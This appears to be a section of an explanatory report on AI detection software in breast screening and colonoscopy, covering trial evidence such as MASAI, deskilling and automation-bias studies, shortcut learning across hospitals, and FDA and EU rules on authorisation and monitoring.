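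The early systems showed some promise as a substitute for a second reader. In a 2008 British trial, one reader with the software found almost as many cancers as two readers without it, but called back slightly more women. American clinics mostly added the software to a single reader, where it brought no measurable benefit in ordinary use. The accuracy studies had measured the software's marks correctly, but they could not show how radiologists would respond to those marks.

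### MASAI and other breast-screening studies

Newer systems use deep learning, and researchers have tested them in screening programmes. The largest randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations, about 90% of the total, and two read the rest. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

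The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

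| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. This is much better evidence than there was for the early software, because it covers the decisions radiologists made about real patients.

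In the MASAI trial, the rate of interval cancers with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, which is a stronger claim than the interval supports. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit fell just below that. MASAI therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, with far less work for radiologists.

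The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. For the AI group, that is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, because it found more cancers at screening. Finding cancers that grow too slowly to ever harm the woman also raises sensitivity. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers.

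Later screening rounds should show whether the other extra cancers were found early, in which case similar cancers will be diagnosed later in the comparison group. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). Nobody has yet shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

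Other studies had similar results, although they tested different uses of the software. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD found that AI could replace one of two radiologists without reducing cancer detection. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, adding AI raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review calculates a pooled ratio for these two studies and MASAI but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

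*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. They called back about the same share of women in both groups. PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

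### Missed polyps in tandem trials

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for polyps on live video while steering the instrument, and can overlook one or never bring it into view. Tandem trials measure these misses by giving each patient two colonoscopies in a row, one with detection software and one without, in random order. A polyp found only in the second examination counts as a miss for the first.

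These trials concentrate on adenomas, the polyps that most often develop into cancer. The review *Third Eye?* describes two such trials. In one, doctors who used the software first missed 13.9% of adenomas, compared with 40.0% for doctors who began without it. In the other, the rates were 15.5% and 32.4%. Shao, Yan and colleagues (2022) pooled several trials in *Effects of ai-assisted colonoscopy on adenoma miss rate/adenoma detection rate* and calculated miss rates of 13.2% with the software and 28.8% without it.

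The true miss rates are probably higher, since both examinations can miss the same polyp. Suppose the software lets doctors find 80% of adenomas instead of 70%, and misses in the two examinations are independent. Of 100 adenomas, a doctor who starts with the software finds 80, and the second examination, without it, finds 14 of the remaining 20. The trial would report a miss rate of 14/94, or 15%, when the true rate is 20%. For doctors who start without the software, it would report 26% instead of 30%. The difference between the two methods would be nearly correct. Software can't detect a polyp that stays hidden behind a fold, and a tandem trial will often miss that polyp too.

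### Small polyps and advanced ones

Most trials give each patient one colonoscopy and compare adenoma detection rates, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. The detection rate was 44.7% with software and 36.7% without it.

The benefit was smaller for advanced growths, meaning cancers and adenomas that are large or look more dangerous under a microscope. In the 22 trials that reported them, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients when they used software and 11.5% when they did not. This increase of 1.2 percentage points is statistically significant, but the increase for adenomas of all kinds was 8 points.

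Individual trials have had mixed results on whether the software helps doctors find advanced adenomas. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* lists a trial of 3,059 patients in which the detection rate rose from 4.9% to 6.6%, and smaller trials in which it didn't rise. In a more recent trial of 1,373 patients, summarised in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the rate was 5.5% with the software and 7.6% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection of adenomas overall didn't improve in that trial either, but doctors using the software found sessile serrated lesions in more patients (9.0% against 6.0%). These flat polyps are easy to miss and can also become cancerous.

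Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested the software on 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals with high detection rates. Doctors found an average of 1.41 adenomas per patient with the software and 1.20 without it. About three quarters of the extra adenomas were no larger than 5 millimetres, and the number of advanced adenomas was almost the same. More patients in the software group had to return for another colonoscopy within three to five years (10.4% against 7.2%). These repeat visits use appointments that other patients may need more.

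Supporters argue that small adenomas still matter. Hsu's team cites research in which each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer between examinations. But that research compared different doctors, and a doctor with a high rate probably inspects the bowel more thoroughly and also finds more of the dangerous growths. Software that mainly adds tiny adenomas could raise the rate without giving patients the same protection.

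Studies of routine use have also had mixed results. Zhou reports that her Stanford clinic saw no improvement in a three-month trial and stopped using the software. The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, who equipped randomly selected US veterans' hospitals with the software and analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at the equipped hospitals and fell slightly at the others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Because the study compared whole hospitals, doctors could not improve the result by using the software only on suitable patients.

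No randomised trial has shown that AI detection software for colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, as *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes. An analysis of American health records found that after clinics adopted AI, cancers between examinations occurred at nearly half the earlier rate, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). That result is encouraging, but a comparison with earlier practice can't separate the software's effect from that of other factors, such as better equipment or differences in length of follow-up. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software because the evidence on long-term outcomes was so uncertain.

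### Detection rates without the software

Doctors who get used to the software might also become worse at finding polyps without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

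The main objection is that the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists. The clinics performed almost twice as many of these colonoscopies in the later period. Budzyń's team acknowledges this and adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain. Zhou adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. Doctors in busier clinics may have hurried, which would have lowered detection even without any loss of skill.

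The colonoscopies with the software switched on also raise doubts. In the later period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it in the earlier period. If the software helps, either the doctors' skill had declined by more than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A large loss of skill within three months seems unlikely in doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. But inattention could set in faster, and an eye-tracking study that both Budzyń's team and Zhou cite found that doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on.

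Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) examined the question in a study planned in advance, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
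|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. Once they no longer had it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range. The two studies counted different things, since the Polish team included adenomas of any size, but the Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely. The evidence on trainees is weaker because some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

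Budzyń's team also suggested that doctors' loss of skill might explain some of the benefit in earlier trials. If doctors become worse at unaided examinations during a trial, the software looks better by comparison. Hsu's team checked for this in Taiwan and found that the unaided detection rate held steady, at 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second.

Some critics think the word "deskilling" is misleading. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They recommend that clinics schedule regular work without the software and separately track performance with and without it. Both steps are inexpensive and would be useful even if the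 Polish result turns out to be wrong, because software sometimes breaks down.

### New hospitals and scanners

A trial tests the software with particular scanners and patients, and its results may not carry over to others. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays. A network trained on images from two American hospital systems had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from those systems and 0.82 on images from a third. These networks classified whole images instead of drawing boxes, but a detector can also learn shortcuts that work less well on images from other hospitals.

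The team found that the model was probably using an image's hospital as a clue to whether the patient had pneumonia. At one of the two training sites, Mount Sinai, 34% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other. A network could identify the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time, perhaps from metal markers or the way the hospital processed its images. Ranking the images only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital gave an AUROC of 0.86. This shortcut raises a model's score on images from the same hospitals, so developers need to test on images from hospitals that contributed nothing to training.

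The images can also change within one hospital. De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial breast-screening system on past mammograms of 55,916 women in Scotland. At the threshold set in advance, the system would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests, while the screening service had recalled 5%. Adjusting the threshold to local images lowered its recall rate to 13%. The researchers found that a software update on the mammography machines had roughly tripled the system's recall rate, although the detection system had not changed. They had to set a separate threshold for each version of the mammography software.

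A radiologist might not notice such a change in the images, just as people barely notice some of the mild corruptions in benchmark tests. The Scottish findings also limit what other countries can conclude from MASAI, which used one detection system and one type of mammography machine. A hospital with different machines should first run the software on its own past images.

### Doctors misled by wrong marks

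Doctors can correct the software's errors only if they judge its marks independently. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists do this by asking 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
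| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The radiologists in the experiment rated whole mammograms, and radiologists may take more care with real patients. The result still shows that a doctor and the software are not two independent checks.

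A missing mark can also mislead. Alberdi and others (2004) found that readers were more likely to overlook a cancer when early detection software had failed to mark it than when they had no software at all. One remedy is to have radiologists record an opinion before seeing the marks, as they were supposed to do with the early systems. This takes more time and isn't possible in a live colonoscopy, where the box appears while the doctor is still searching.

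When detection software marks harmless tissue during a colonoscopy, doctors may remove it unnecessarily. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the software increases removals of harmless polyps by about 11% to 39%. But Hsu's team found almost no difference (4.6% of patients against 4.1%), so doctors can apparently learn to dismiss most false marks.

Frequent alerts may also wear doctors out. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analyzed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 49.9% of patients during their first three procedures of the day but in only 39.9% later. Without the software, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The study was not originally designed for this analysis, and harder cases may come later in the day. If other clinics confirm the pattern, they could schedule shorter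 sessions or raise the confidence threshold to reduce alerts.

### What the FDA accepts as evidence

The FDA places most detection software in its middle risk class. A company can usually sell a new product after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The evidence normally includes a test of the software alone against labelled images, and often a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same past cases with and without the software. The FDA generally doesn't require proof that patients live longer or develop fewer cancers.

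Similar evidence proved misleading for early mammography software. In 2020, five years after Lehman's study, the FDA moved that type of software from its highest risk class to the middle one. Reader studies use sets with far more cancers than a clinic would see, and the readers know that their answers don't affect anyone's treatment. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that AI beat radiologists in reader studies of digital mammograms, with a pooled AUROC of 0.87 against their 0.81. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary screening, the two performed about equally well.

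The FDA sometimes has evidence from trials in which doctors use the software on real patients. In 2021, it authorised GI Genius, the first detection software for colonoscopy, based on a randomised trial in Italy. In the main analysis of 263 patients, doctors found adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of those examined with the software and 42.0% of those examined without it. The trial did not measure whether the software reduced later cancers.

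Supporters of the FDA's approach can reply that a trial large enough to measure deaths would take many years, by which time the software would be obsolete. Requiring such a trial for every product would also keep useful tools from patients. A reasonable compromise would be to authorise software on detection results and require the company to collect data on interval cancers afterwards. MASAI measured interval cancers for one system in less than five years from the first patient to the final results.

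### Updates and monitoring

A company that changes its software may need new permission from the FDA. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA's guidance from December 2024 asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner
- the method for making and testing each change, including the results it must achieve
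- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A good plan for a mammography system might require every new version to match the old one's sensitivity on a fixed set of images without adding false marks. But such a plan covers only changes the company makes to its own product. In Scotland, the mammography machines changed and the detection system stayed the same, so only monitoring at the hospital would have revealed the problem.

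Companies must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. This reporting works poorly for missed lesions because nothing appears to go wrong when software fails to mark a cancer. If the doctor misses it too, the patient may not learn of it for a year or two. The FDA can order a company to study a product after release, but it leaves most routine monitoring to companies and hospitals.

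A hospital can easily detect some failures, such as a sharp rise in the share of women the software flags. If an update triples that share from 5% to 15%, the software will flag about 30 of the next 200 women instead of 10. A loss of sensitivity is much harder to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a hospital would need about 290 cancers before the change and 290 after it. At MASAI's rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening some 36,000 women in each period and then waiting for the interval cancers to appear. Hospitals could find out sooner by running the software on a fixed set of past cancer images after each software update. To test a scanner update as well, they would need new images from the updated scanner.

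### European rules

In the European Union, detection software must meet the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs a diagnosis is in class IIa, or a higher class if an error could cause serious harm. For these classes, an independent organization called a notified body reviews the company's evidence before the product goes on sale. The company must evaluate the clinical data, keep collecting data after release and report regularly on safety. Its technical file partly serves the same purpose as a safety case. Like the FDA, the regulation doesn't generally require a trial that measures deaths.

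The EU's AI Act also treats AI in medical devices that need this kind of review as high-risk, so companies must show that their data suit the intended patients and setting, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which Dratsch's radiologists showed. It also lets companies describe future changes in advance, much as they can in the FDA's change control plans.

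These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main safeguard for patients in the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law. Manufacturers had requested this to avoid overlapping requirements.
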